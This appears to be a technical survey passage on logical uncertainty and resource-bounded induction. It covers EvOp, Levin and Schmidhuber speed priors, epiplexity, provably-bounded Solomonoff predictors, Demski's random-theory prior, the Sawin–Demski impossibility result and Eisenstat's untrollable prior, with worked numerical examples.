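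The same thing could happen with computations. In the paper's example, the coins are chaotic parts of a physics simulation, and each large simulation contains many copies of the same part. Forecasters who make extreme guesses about those parts will sometimes be right about many of them at once.

You might try to fix this by giving later predictions less weight. If prediction n has a weight proportional to 1/n, each coin counts about equally and the gamblers lose their advantage. But if the forecasters predict the kth coin 10^(10^k) times, the latest coin again has about nine tenths of the total weight. You would have to choose the weights to suit the delays in each environment, and Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as little better than telling the learner which forecaster to trust.

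Other researchers have since developed methods that adapt to unbounded delays. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) shows how a single learner can adjust its learning rate by tracking how much feedback is outstanding. These methods can't bring the average regret to zero in the coin example, because the argument about the two gamblers applies to every forecaster.

### Counting one prediction at a time

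Garrabrant and colleagues restore convergence with an algorithm called EvOp (for "eventually optimal"), which compares two forecasters on only a sparse subsequence of their predictions. After it counts one prediction, it waits for the answer to arrive, then counts the next prediction on which the two forecasters clearly disagree. In the coin example, it counts at most one prediction per coin.

The gamblers then can't win back their losses with one lucky coin. After 100 coins, "always 1/2" has a loss of 25 and a gambler has an expected loss of 50. A gambler is level or ahead only if he guesses wrong on at most 25 coins, which has a probability of less than one in a million.

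EvOp scores each forecaster against every other forecaster by the difference in their losses on the counted predictions. It follows the forecaster whose worst score is lowest. Each score includes a small allowance in favour of the forecaster being judged, so a challenger needs a larger total lead the longer it takes. With squared error, a forecast that differs from the correct probability by d has an average loss d² higher than the correct forecast. EvOp sets the allowance below this difference, so a forecaster that keeps making clear errors still gets an arbitrarily bad score, while the correct forecaster's score stays bounded.

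Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if some forecaster in the collection predicts optimally on a subsequence of questions, EvOp's loss on that subsequence converges to that forecaster's loss. EvOp can therefore do well on the predictable part of a mixed sequence. For example, if the questions alternate between which programs halt and what the remote digits of pi are, failure on the halting questions should not worsen its predictions of the digits.

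The proof relies on several assumptions:

- A random process generates the answers, so each question has a correct probability given what has been revealed.
- The forecasters can be put in a list, which may be infinite, and at least one of them always makes a prediction.
- One of them is exactly optimal on the subsequence, and with probability 1 the answer to everything it predicts eventually arrives.
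- The loss function curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount and has a limit on its steepness. Squared error qualifies, but log loss does not, because it becomes infinitely steep as the probability approaches 0.

The theorem requires the list to contain an optimal forecaster, which is a demanding condition. If the right probability is 0.1 and the best forecaster in the list always outputs 0.11, the theorem doesn't guarantee that EvOp will match it. Garrabrant and colleagues left open the problem of matching the best imperfect forecaster.

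Convergence can also be extremely slow. If the answer to question n arrives at time 2^n, the first five questions EvOp can count are numbers 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the sixth is a number with 19,729 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a bound on how long convergence takes, but they say that calling the bound weak "is an understatement".

### From coins back to computations

The digits of pi are not random, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Garrabrant and colleagues chose random answers to avoid defining the correct probability of a fact that is already determined. Their proof carries over to individual sequences that pass every computable test for randomness, but this doesn't help in practice, because no computable forecaster can do better than 1/2 on such a sequence. They need sequences that merely look random to fast forecasters. They expected EvOp to succeed on those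 too, but didn't know of a satisfactory way to define them. The definition of an irreducible pattern is of this kind, made for one particular test.

Even with such a definition, EvOp would learn only frequencies. Garrabrant and colleagues see no reason to expect its probabilities to fit the logical relations between sentences, for example that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation should add up to about 1. The Benford learner is not designed to satisfy the probability axioms in the limit either, and the 2015 preprint left open whether any machine could satisfy them and also pass the generalised Benford test.

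In its announcement *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported this work, treats frequencies and logical relations as separate problems. By then Garrabrant and his colleagues had a solution for each, but the methods for one did not seem to help with the other, and the institute describes the two solutions as difficult to reconcile. Later in 2016 they published logical induction, which handles logical relations and also learns the right frequencies on pseudorandom sequences.

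## Does a prior that charges for running time help?

A time limit treats a program that finishes one step late like a program that never finishes. A speed prior instead lets every program run for as long as it needs, but gives it less weight the longer it takes. Unlike Solomonoff's universal prior, a speed prior is computable, and it gives the right frequency for some sequences that take too much computation to work out.

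### Levin's measure and Levin search

To charge for time, you need an exchange rate between steps of computation and bits of program. Leonid Levin's rate is one bit for each doubling of the running time. If t(p, x) is the number of steps program p takes to print x, the Levin complexity of x is

Kt(x) = the smallest value of length(p) + log₂ t(p, x) over all programs p that print x

A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps scores 20 + 10 = 30. A 25-bit program that prints the same string in 8 steps scores 25 + 3 = 28, so it gets more weight despite being longer.

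The measure corresponds to a search method called Levin search. In a 2021 talk, Levin recalled noticing that Kolmogorov's and Solomonoff's universal constructions also yield an algorithm for search problems that is optimal up to a constant factor. In phase i, Levin search runs every program of length l ≤ i for 2^(i − l) steps and checks whether any has printed a solution. Each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. The 20-bit program above gets its 1,024 steps in phase 30, and 30 is also its score.

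If no program is the beginning of another, phase i takes at most 2^i steps, and all phases up to and including i take at most 2^(i+1). Levin search therefore finds the solution that an l-bit program produces in at most 2^(l+1) times that program's running time. This factor doesn't depend on the size of the problem, but for a 100-bit program it is about 2.5 × 10^30.

### Two speed priors

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, turned these phases into a prior, which he had first proposed in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. He gives phase i a weight of 2^−i, and within each phase he weights programs by length as Solomonoff does:

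S(x) = the sum over i of 2^−i × (the sum of 2^−length(p) over programs p that print x in phase i)

You can sample from this prior by tossing coins. You toss a coin until it lands heads, and if that takes i tosses, you allow 2^i steps of computation. You then run the universal machine, tossing a coin for each program bit it reads and halving the allowance each time. Schmidhuber wanted the total prior probability of all strings that can't be computed within t steps to be inversely proportional to t.

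Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, propose a variant that uses Levin's score directly:

S_Kt(x) = the sum of 2^−length(p) / t(p, x) over all programs p that print x

Under this prior, strings that take more than a billion steps to compute together have at most a billionth of the probability. Filan and colleagues also show that Schmidhuber's prior equals, up to a constant factor, the sum of 2^(−2 × length(p)) / t(p, x). A program's length counts twice because a longer program reaches x in a later phase and also has less weight within each phase. The 20-bit program with 1,024 steps gets a weight of 2^−30 in the variant but about 2^−50 in Schmidhuber's prior.

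Under both priors, fast programs eventually outweigh slower ones. Suppose a 100-bit program prints n bits in n³ steps and a 160-bit program prints the same bits in n² steps. Their Levin scores are 100 + 3 log₂ n and 160 + 2 log₂ n, so the faster program has the lower score once n passes 2^60, or about 10^18.

### How well they predict

Solomonoff's predictor loses at most l bits in total on a sequence that an l-bit program prints, however slow the program is. The same derivation works for S_Kt, except that the program's weight keeps shrinking as it runs. The total loss on the first n bits is at most

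l + log₂ t(p, first n bits)

If a 100-bit program takes n² steps, this comes to about 140 bits after a million symbols. A predictor that always guesses the more likely bit therefore makes at most 140 mistakes. For any sequence computable in polynomial time, the number of mistakes grows no faster than log n.

Filan and colleagues also cover random sequences. They require an algorithm that computes the probabilities of the true source in polynomial time, to within a constant factor. If L is the expected loss of a predictor that knows the source, the S_Kt predictor's expected loss exceeds L by at most

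2D + 2√(L × D)

where D grows no faster than log n and each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a coin gives 1 with probability 1/3. The best policy is to guess 0 every time, which is wrong about 333,333 times in a million tosses. If D is 100, S_Kt makes at most about 11,700 additional mistakes.

Filan and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound for Schmidhuber's prior only when the sequence is deterministic. A program that prints random data must contain the random choices, and Schmidhuber's prior counts those bits twice. For such data, their proof therefore gives only a useless bound proportional to n. They suspect that the logarithmic bound is false in this case but leave the question open.

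### What they cost to compute

| | Variant S_Kt | Schmidhuber's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Sources with a useful loss bound | Random and deterministic, polynomial time | Deterministic, polynomial time |
| Known time to approximate, any string of n bits | Doubly exponential in n | Exponential in n |
| Known time on a sequence computable in polynomial time | Exponential | Polynomial |

To approximate either prior, you run the phases until the remaining programs can add only a little probability. In Schmidhuber's prior, everything after phase k adds at most 2^−k, but in S_Kt, programs longer than k bits can add as much as about 1/k, because there are so many of them and some may run quickly. Ignoring smaller factors, approximating the probability of a 20-bit string to within 10% takes about 44 phases and 10^15 steps for Schmidhuber's prior. For S_Kt, the same method takes about 21 million phases,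 and the last phase alone can take 2^21,000,000 steps.

Neither prior can be approximated this closely in polynomial time for all strings. Putnam's argument applies again: given a polynomial-time approximation, one could construct a sequence that it predicts badly. That sequence would itself be computable in polynomial time, so the loss bounds would cover it, and an approximation this close would have to predict it well, which is a contradiction.

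You can get a polynomial-time predictor by fixing the time limit in advance. Filan and colleagues describe a 1989 method by Vladimir Vovk that does this, but it succeeds only on sources within the chosen limit. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes an "anytime" algorithm, which you can stop whenever you need an answer. It splits its time equally between the two possibilities whenever the machine reads a random bit. If you stop it after t steps, its latest estimates define a computable prior. The universal mixture includes that prior among its hypotheses, so the prior's total loss can be lower than the mixture's by at most a fixed number of bits.

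### Three ways to encode one sequence

Suppose that a sequence looks like tosses of a coin that gives 1 with probability 1/3, and that no quick method predicts it any better. A 100-bit program computes the first n bits exactly, but takes 2^n steps. Ignoring constants, S_Kt has three main ways to encode the data:

- The exact program scores 100 + n, because log₂ 2^n is n.
- A lookup table, which is a program that contains the n bits and copies them out, scores n + log₂ n.
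- A biased-coin code gives common strings shorter descriptions than rare ones. Each 1 costs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and each 0 costs about 0.58. With a third of the bits being 1s, the average is 0.918 bits per symbol, so the code scores about 0.918n.

| Bits seen | Exact program, 2^n steps | Exact program, 2^(n/2) steps | Lookup table | Biased-coin code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 150 | 107 | 92 |
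| 239 | 339 | 219.5 | 247 | 219.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 600 | 1,010 | 918 |

When the exact program takes 2^n steps, the biased-coin code has the most weight, and its lead grows with n. After 1,000 bits, it has about 2^92 times the weight of the lookup table and 2^182 times the weight of the exact program. Encoding a 1 adds 1.58 bits to this code, so S_Kt predicts a 1 with probability 2^−1.58, or 1/3, which is the right answer for someone who can't do the computation. Solomonoff's predictor would instead have settled on the exact program and become nearly certain of each bit.

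Now suppose the exact program needs only 2^(n/2) steps. It scores 100 + n/2 and has the best score from about n = 239. From then on, S_Kt gives increasing weight to whatever bit the program prints next, so you have to run the program to know the prediction. At n = 239 this takes about 10^36 steps, or about 30 billion years on a computer that does 10^18 steps per second. For someone with an ordinary computer, 1/3 is still the right answer, but S_Kt no longer gives it.

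In Schmidhuber's prior, this happens even in the first case. That prior counts length twice, so the exact program scores 200 + n and the biased-coin code scores about 1.84n. The exact program again outweighs the biased-coin code from about n = 239, although it needs 2^n steps.

The crossover depends on Levin's exchange rate, under which saving one bit offsets a doubling of running time. The exact program saves 0.918 bits per symbol compared with the biased-coin code, which offsets a running time that grows by a factor of up to 1.89 per symbol. Any exact program whose running time grows more slowly than this will eventually outweigh the biased-coin code under S_Kt, whatever your own computing budget is.

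Even in the first case, a reasoner using the known method of approximating S_Kt would have the answer before arriving at 1/3, because the method runs so many phases that it finishes the exact program. The formula would then give the computed bit almost no weight. So the speed prior changes which hypotheses count for most, and sometimes the result matches what a reasoner with limited time should believe, but the prior doesn't describe how such a reasoner could arrive at that belief. It also needs all the earlier bits before it can predict the next one, so it doesn't help with the Benford sentences, whose answers arrive too late or never.

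### Fast to generate, hard to predict

A program can be fast and still be very hard to find. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe such generators exist, though nobody has proved it.

Suppose a 1,000-bit generator with a 256-bit seed prints a million bits in 2^30 steps. Its Levin score is 1,000 + 256 + 30 = 1,286, so S_Kt loses at most 1,286 bits on the entire string and assigns most of the bits a probability near 1. But the obvious way to find the seed is to try up to 2^256 possibilities, and no feasible predictor can predict each bit with noticeably better than 1/2 accuracy. Once the observed output determines the seed, the remaining bits are uncomputed consequences. S_Kt predicts them as if they had already been computed, because it penalizes the time needed to run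 the program with the right seed but not the time needed to find that seed.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define information relative to a computing budget in a way that avoids this. They consider only programs that take at most T(n) steps to calculate the probability of any n-bit string or to draw a sample. From these they choose the program that minimizes the sum of its length and its expected log loss. That program's expected log loss is the "time-bounded entropy", the part of the data that looks random to an observer with this budget. Its length is the "epiplexity", the structure that the observer can extract.

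For pseudorandom output of n bits, Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy for polynomial-time observers is almost n, while the Levin complexity stays close to the length of the seed. Their definition would also give the desired answer in both versions of the coin example, with the biased coin as the best model. A budget of n³ steps excludes the exact program once n reaches 30, whether that program takes 2^n or 2^(n/2) steps.

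This definition identifies the best model that fits the budget but gives no way to find that model within the budget. Finzi and colleagues call a direct search over programs intractable and use neural networks to estimate the quantities they define. The definition also averages over the true source of the data, which isn't available to a predictor.

How hard the search must be is a question in complexity theory. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys results that connect prediction with the problem of recognising strings that have short, fast programs. If a small circuit produces 10,000 labels, the labels add little more than the circuit's description to the complexity of the data, whereas random labels add about 10,000 bits. An algorithm that detects this difference can be turned into a predictor. Goldberg and Kabanets show that an efficient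 method of measuring time-bounded complexity for typical random strings would yield efficient learners that predict almost as well as the best small circuit, even when no small circuit fits the data exactly. But the survey notes that learning in such general settings is intractable if standard cryptographic conjectures are true. In that case, a faster way of computing the speed prior won't make it a practical general predictor, although more restricted kinds of data may be manageable.

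### Lookup tables, brute force and approximate models

In *Limited agents need approximate induction*, Charlie Steiner (writing as Manfred, 2015) thinks the requirement to reproduce the data exactly is a large part of the problem. If you give a supercomputer 50 years of stock prices and have it search for programs that print them, it runs out of time before it finds a useful one. He argues that using logical uncertainty to estimate what Solomonoff induction would have predicted doesn't help either, because the methods he knew of relied on proofs about what the programs do, and searching for these proofs is just as hard. People who make predictions in practice smooth their data, discard noise and use models they know are somewhat wrong.

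Manfred shows how an imperfect model can still have weight in Solomonoff's scheme. You add a list of its mistakes. If the model gets a fraction P of N bits wrong, you can divide the data into blocks of L bits and record how many errors each block contains and where they are. The list takes roughly

(N/L) × log₂(P × L) + N × P × log₂ L

bits. With a million bits, an error rate of 1% and blocks of 1,000 bits, this is about 103,000 bits. The model is then worth having if its own description takes less than the remaining 897,000. It also makes a prediction, because continuations in which the model is right need no new entry in the list. The biased-coin code works on the same principle: its model is "always 0", and it encodes the exceptions as efficiently as possible.

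This explains how a good rough model can be useful, but Manfred has no general way to find one or to estimate its future accuracy. Knowing how much detail a model leaves out isn't enough to estimate its accuracy, because small omissions can matter a lot. In his example, a small difference in the starting conditions can completely change a hurricane's route. He also points out that the probabilities within a single model don't include your uncertainty about whether you chose the right model. In the comments, V_V added that if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, some learning tasks are inherently intractable, so any guarantee covering all tasks must be very weak.

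For mathematical sentences, the ideal approximate model lies between a lookup table of settled sentences, which is fast but gives no answer for new ones, and a brute-force proof search, which eventually gets every provable sentence right but may take too long. A speed prior does remove the program that worried Wei Dai, which searches all proofs up to length 10^100, because the search multiplies the program's running time by about 2^(10^100) and so adds about 10^100 to its score.

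A shorter search can still outweigh quick programs, however. Suppose you settled your sentences with a search that took 2^60 steps. The prior penalizes a program that repeats the search by only 60 bits for its running time. A quick program of the same length that gives each possible value of a remote digit of pi a probability of 1/10 loses about 0.47 bits per sentence, so the search overtakes it after about 128 sentences. If the search then continues to the next unsettled sentence, each doubling of its running time adds only one bit to the penalty, and you again need an answer you haven't computed.

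A prior could penalise time more heavily, for example by one bit per step. The search would then incur a penalty of about 10^18 bits for its 2^60 steps and get far less weight than its rivals, but a lookup table that copies out 1,000 answers in about 1,000 steps would have a total penalty of only about 2,000 bits. A heavy enough time penalty favours memorising answers over any rule that takes substantial computation to apply. Neither penalty rate guarantees that the quick, approximate rule gets the most weight.

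### Learning what you can bound

Zimmermann and Cremers's *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound* describes a predictor that lets a program run for as long as a proof can justify, instead of penalising slow programs at a fixed rate. What the predictor can learn therefore depends on the axioms used in those proofs.

A function is total if its program finishes on every input. The predictor goes through the theorems of its axiom system one at a time and looks for proofs that particular functions are total. At stage n, it takes the largest value at n of all the functions it has proved total so far. This value, g(n), is the time limit. The predictor then does the following:

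1. Run every program of up to n bits until it has printed n bits or used g(n) steps.
2. Discard a program for good if it prints a wrong bit.
3. Suspend a program that runs out of time, giving it zero weight for now.
4. Give each remaining program a weight of 2^−length, halved once for every time it has returned from suspension.
5. Predict the next bit from the remaining programs, or give 1/2 to each value if none remain.

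The halving prevents a program that repeatedly falls behind and catches up from keeping a fixed share of the weight.

Zimmermann and Cremers prove that this predictor learns any sequence generated by a program whose running time is bounded by a function that the axioms prove total. "Learns" means that the probability of the correct continuation, however long, converges to 1. From some point on, the program always meets the time limit, so its weight stops shrinking. Any program that doesn't print the right sequence within a provable time bound is discarded, stays suspended, or returns from suspension so often that its weight goes to zero. Very long programs start with little weight.

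Stronger axioms allow a predictor to learn more sequences. A weak system called RCA₀ proves the totality of exactly the primitive recursive functions, roughly those you can compute with loops whose number of repetitions is set in advance. They include 2^n but not the Ackermann function, which grows faster than all of them. Peano arithmetic proves that the Ackermann function is total, so a predictor based on it can learn sequences whose computation time grows as fast as that function. But Peano arithmetic can't prove the totality of some even faster-growing functions, such as Goodstein's.

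This fits with Putnam's result. Because the predictor is computable, his procedure builds a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. By the theorem, the axioms can't prove any bound on the time needed to compute that sequence. A predictor with stronger axioms can learn it, but there will be another computable sequence that the new predictor never learns.

The theorem describes what a predictor can eventually learn and doesn't account for how much computation that takes. In the coin example, a function that grows like 2^n is provably total even in RCA₀, so the predictor eventually runs the exact program for all the steps it needs and becomes certain of each bit. Zimmermann and Cremers consider only deterministic programs and leave probabilistic ones to future work, so the theorem doesn't cover when the predictor should settle for 1/3.

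They also consider a world that produces its data in step with the predictor, so that the average time per bit stays below a fixed limit. A bound of n² steps is then eventually large enough for every sequence, and RCA₀ is enough to learn them all. You could turn a slow sequence into one of this kind by adding a clock signal that marks the time between bits. In their view, Solomonoff induction is uncomputable because the predictor doesn't know how much time went into producing the next bit.

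This is a reasonable assumption about a physical process that you watch as it happens. It doesn't help with a remote digit of pi, because someone can ask you about the digit before anyone or anything has computed it.

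## Can a prior over logical theories replace a prior over programs?

Speed priors, like the universal prior, assign weight to programs, including programs that mark both a sentence and its negation as true. Assigning weight instead to theories, meaning sets of sentences that don't contradict each other, avoids this. The probabilities are then logically consistent by construction, but finding the contradictions also takes computation.

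The approach goes back to Gaifman's 1964 theorem about coherent assignments. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) explains that every such assignment is a weighted mixture of consistent completions of the axioms. The probability of a sentence is therefore the total weight of the completions that contain it. The theorem allows any weights, so you still have to choose them.

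### Building a theory at random

Demski's 2012 prior gets its weights from a random process. You generate sentences by choosing each symbol at random, so short sentences come up more often. You keep a sentence only if it is consistent with the axioms and everything you have kept so far. You continue forever, and the probability of a sentence is the chance that you eventually keep it.

This is coherent. A theorem never contradicts a consistent theory, so you will keep it when it comes up, and every theorem eventually does. If you have kept A, and A implies B, you can never keep anything that contradicts B, so you will eventually keep B too. B is therefore at least as probable as A.

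For example, suppose the only sentences are A, not-A, B and not-B, you draw each equally often, and A implies B.

| First sentence drawn | Chance of ending up with A | Chance of ending up with B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| not-A | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 |
| not-B | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 3/8 | 5/8 |

No program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent, so Demski approximates the prior. To estimate the probability of a sentence A, his program builds many random theories, adding one sentence at a time. After each addition, it searches for a contradiction for a limited time and removes the sentence if it finds one. It stops building a theory once the theory contains A or not-A, and its estimate is the fraction of theories that contain A. The time limit rises with each new theory. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so undetected contradictions become rarer and the estimate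 converges to A's probability under the prior.

In the example, a search too short to discover that A implies B gives both sentences a probability of 1/2. A longer search gives A 3/8 and B 5/8. The program treats a theorem whose proof is too long to find like a sentence with no proof, so the theorem can have a probability well below 1. Demski also expects a general law to become more probable as the program finds instances of it, even if the law's proof is too long to find, but he says he can't make this precise without further assumptions.

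Suppose the search quickly establishes that a remote digit of pi has exactly one value but can't compute which. If you draw the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" equally often, and their negations equally often, each value has probability 1/10 by symmetry. This estimate doesn't depend on experience with other digits. The same symmetry suggests a probability of about 1/2 that a computation returns an error, even if computations of that type return an error only one time in ten.

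Even an axiom that states the frequency may not help. Suppose the axiom is that exactly 90% of the numbers below 10^100 have some property. If a number is short to write, you will probably draw "it has the property" or "it doesn't" long before the axiom rules out either sentence. The probability that the number has the property may therefore stay closer to 1/2 than to 0.9.

### Why coherence in the limit is not enough

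The convergence proof doesn't restrict the estimates at any particular time, so a method that waits for each computation to finish would converge too. Even if we require certainty at stage n about every theorem with a proof of length n or less, the estimate for a theorem can still be arbitrary until n reaches the length of its shortest proof.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore propose a stronger condition, inductive coherence, which they originally called uniform coherence. It looks at a new sentence at each stage, instead of waiting for the estimate of a single sentence to settle. Let Mₙ(φ) be the estimate for sentence φ at stage n, and consider sequences of sentences that a fast program can print, with the nth sentence appearing within polynomial time in n. The estimates are inductively coherent if:

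- Mₙ of a fixed contradiction converges to 0.
- Mₙ(φₙ) converges whenever each sentence in the sequence provably implies the next.
- Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) converges to 1 whenever, for every n, the axioms prove that exactly one of the three sentences is true.

The third condition is the most important. If every φₙ is a theorem, using a contradiction for both ψₙ and χₙ shows that Mₙ(φₙ) converges to 1. So if a fast program lists true statements about computations, the estimates for those statements approach 1 at a rate that doesn't depend on how long their proofs are.

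Similarly, suppose that φₙ and ψₙ are provably equivalent for every n. Exactly one of φₙ and not-φₙ is true, and exactly one of ψₙ and not-φₙ is true. Therefore

Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(not-φₙ) → 1 and Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(not-φₙ) → 1

Subtracting one from the other shows that the estimates for φₙ and ψₙ converge to each other, even if nobody has proved or disproved either sentence. Kosoy had pointed out that the known theorems about the universal prior don't guarantee this kind of agreement between unseen bits.

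Inductive coherence also implies coherence in the limit, because a fast program can print the same sentence over and over. The three conditions then apply to the successive probability estimates for that sentence.

### Drawing machines that list sentences

To satisfy these conditions, Garrabrant and colleagues modify Demski's prior to draw programs instead of single sentences. You choose a program by flipping coins, as in the universal prior, and read its output as a list of sentences, which may be infinite. You keep the entire list if it is consistent with everything you have kept so far, and otherwise discard all of it. This gives positive probability to some infinite lists, such as the axioms of Peano arithmetic.

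Suppose a 20-bit program prints only theorems. Each draw has about a one in a million chance of producing it, so it has a 99% chance of appearing within the first 4.8 million draws. Any earlier list that contradicts it must also contradict the axioms, and a long enough search will find that contradiction. From then on, the approximation keeps the program's output. At stage n, it includes the nth theorem without finding a proof, because a program it has accepted printed that theorem.

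Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this approximation is inductively coherent, but it is extremely slow. At stage n, it runs 2^n random programs for 2^n steps each and searches for contradictions with proofs of length up to 2^n. Stage 100 uses about 10^30 programs. Inductive coherence limits how many stages the approximation needs to learn a pattern, but not how long each stage takes, so this property is most informative about computations too long even for these searches.

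The modified prior still isn't known to learn frequencies. Garrabrant and colleagues see no reason to expect an inductively coherent method to assign probability 1/10 to each possible value of a distant digit of pi.

It is also unclear whether priors over theories can replace Solomonoff's prior for ordinary data. Demski's original prior can predict a bit sequence expressed in logic. He conjectures that it would do so roughly as well as a prior over programs that print bits in any order, as pairs such as (40, 1), meaning that bit 40 is 1. A program loses its weight if it later contradicts itself by printing (40, 0). "Roughly" means that the total loss of either prior is at most a fixed multiple of the other's, plus a constant. That would be enough to learn a sequence that some program prints, since the loss would stay finite, but it would be a weak guarantee for random data. If the multiple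 is 2, the bound allows a loss of about 2 bits per toss on a fair coin, while guessing 1/2 every time loses only 1.

*A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that the modified prior lacks the good properties of Solomonoff induction on empirical problems, although the proof is only a sketch with an acknowledged gap.

### Can the prior become certain of a general law?

Demski's prior also has trouble with general laws. One example is the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. If the claim is true, the axioms prove for each particular number that it doesn't encode such a proof, so every instance has probability 1. But the axioms don't refute the opposite claim, that some number does, so the random sampling that defines the prior might draw that claim first and keep it. The law's probability therefore stays below 1, and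 checking more instances can't raise it.

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) constructs a prior that satisfies Gaifman's condition. The probability of "every x has property F" must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n things all have F. This rules out the possibility that the law fails only for something you can't name.

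If the law also starts with positive probability, enough confirming instances will make you nearly certain of it. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(law given the first n instances) = P(law) / P(first n instances)

Suppose the law has probability 0.1, and the probability that all of the first n instances hold falls from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.11 as n increases. The law's probability given those instances is 0.1 divided by that probability, so it rises from 0.2 to 0.5 to about 0.91. Gaifman's condition implies that the probability of the first n instances approaches 0.1 as n grows, so the law's conditional probability approaches 1.

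To construct their prior, Hutter and colleagues list the sentences that are true in at least one model where every false law has a named counterexample. For each sentence, they choose one such model, and they give the ith model a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so the weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1.

This proves that the prior exists but doesn't provide a way to compute it. In pure arithmetic, the Peano axioms settle every individual calculation, so Gaifman's condition gives a law about calculations probability 1 if all its instances are true and 0 otherwise. The same reasoning applies to laws about those laws, and so on. Every true sentence of arithmetic therefore gets probability 1, even if it has no proof, and no program can produce guesses that converge to such an assignment.

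### The Sawin–Demski result

Requiring certainty about only the simplest true laws still has a serious drawback, as Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013. Each instance of such a law can be checked by a finite calculation. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. According to the abstract in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014), a probability assignment that becomes certain of all true laws of this form, and has some plausible coherence properties, must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true sentences of the next kind, which say that for every number there is another number with some checkable property. The twin prime conjecture, that beyond every number there is another pair of primes that differ by 2, is a sentence of this kind.

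The following four properties therefore can't all hold together:

- A program can produce estimates that converge to the assignment.
- The assignment is coherent.
- Every true law with checkable instances has probability 1.
- No true sentence of the next kind has probability 0.

To see why, suppose that an assignment has the first three properties. Write a program p that takes a number n and looks through the stages after n for one at which the estimate for "p halts on every input" is below 1/n. If p finds such a stage, it halts. (A standard theorem in computability theory allows p to refer to its own text.)

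Suppose p runs forever on some n. Then "p never halts on input n" is a true law with checkable instances, because you can check whether p is still running after any given number of steps. The law has probability 1, so "p halts on every input" must have probability 0. The estimates of that second probability must then eventually fall below 1/n, at which point p halts, contradicting the assumption.

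So p halts on every input, which means that for every n, the estimate falls below 1/n at some later stage. Since the estimates converge, their limit must be 0. The sentence "p halts on every input" is true but ends up with probability 0, and further evidence cannot raise it by Bayes' rule.

Demski's 2012 prior gives up certainty about true laws, while the prior of Hutter and colleagues gives up computable estimates.

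### Steering a Bayesian with true theorems

Demski's approximation revises its estimates by searching for longer. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows a problem with learning from proofs by Bayes' rule instead. If you start with a computable assignment of probabilities and condition on each theorem when someone proves it, whoever chooses the theorems can push your beliefs up or down as much as they like without telling you anything false.

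Suppose that A has probability 1/2, and B is a theorem you haven't yet seen proved, with probability 1/2 given A. You then learn that A implies B. This rules out the case where A is true and B is false, which had probability 1/4. The case where both are true has probability 1/4, and the cases where A is false have a total probability of 1/2, so the new probability of A is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3

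If C is another unseen theorem, with probability 1/2 given A, then learning that A implies C leaves 1/6 for A and 2/3 for not-A before renormalizing, so the probability of A falls to (1/6)/(5/6) = 1/5. Each proof has halved the odds on A, from 1:1 to 1:2 to 1:4. Ten such proofs would reduce its probability from 1/2 to 1/1025.

These implications aren't real evidence against A. B is a theorem, so "A implies B" would be true whether or not A was. If A and B were initially independent and you then saw a proof of B, the probability of A would go back up from 1/3 to 1/2. The adversary misleads you by showing you that A implies B without showing you that B is a theorem.

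The adversary never runs out of suitable theorems, provided that your assignment is computable, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and gives no theorem probability 0. If every theorem had probability above 1/2 given A, every refutable sentence would have probability below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. You could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by computing these probabilities, but no program can do this for all sentences of arithmetic. So some theorem must have probability at most 1/2 given A, and the adversary can use it.

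The adversary can instead raise the probability of A by proving that not-A implies various theorems. They can keep the probability of an undecidable sentence swinging between near 0 and near 1 forever by alternating between the two methods. They can also make you almost certain of a false answer to a question that someone will eventually settle. Demski worries more about mathematicians misleading themselves through the order in which they look for proofs.

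One response is to consider how the adversary chose the theorems. If someone shows you balls from a pit, what you learn about the colours of the rest depends on whether they picked at random. A mathematician who expected the adversary to present only evidence against A wouldn't need to lower the probability of A each time. Demski reports this suggestion but had no good way to model it.

### Eisenstat's prior

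Sam Eisenstat later found a simple way to take the order into account, described in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. As in Demski's prior, you draw sentences one at a time and reject those that are inconsistent with the earlier ones. But you check only whether the sentences can all be true under some assignment of true and false to their basic parts, as in a truth table. This check takes finite time. You also treat the sequence as a prediction of the order in which proofs will arrive. When someone proves "A implies B", you condition on this being the next sentence announced, not just on its being true.

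Let μ(A) be the chance of drawing sentence A. While A is unsettled, it could be the next sentence announced, so its probability is at least μ(A). Its negation could also be next, so the probability of A is at most 1 − μ(not-A). If μ(A) and μ(not-A) are both 0.01, no series of proofs can push the probability of A below 0.01 or above 0.99 without settling A.

The adversary can still influence the probability of A somewhat. In the four-sentence example, learning that A implies B reduces it from 1/2 to 3/8. But the probabilities of drawing each sentence add up to 1, so the adversary has to use theorems that are less and less likely to be drawn. You would probably draw A or not-A before the negation of such a theorem, so implications involving the theorem have little effect on A's probability.

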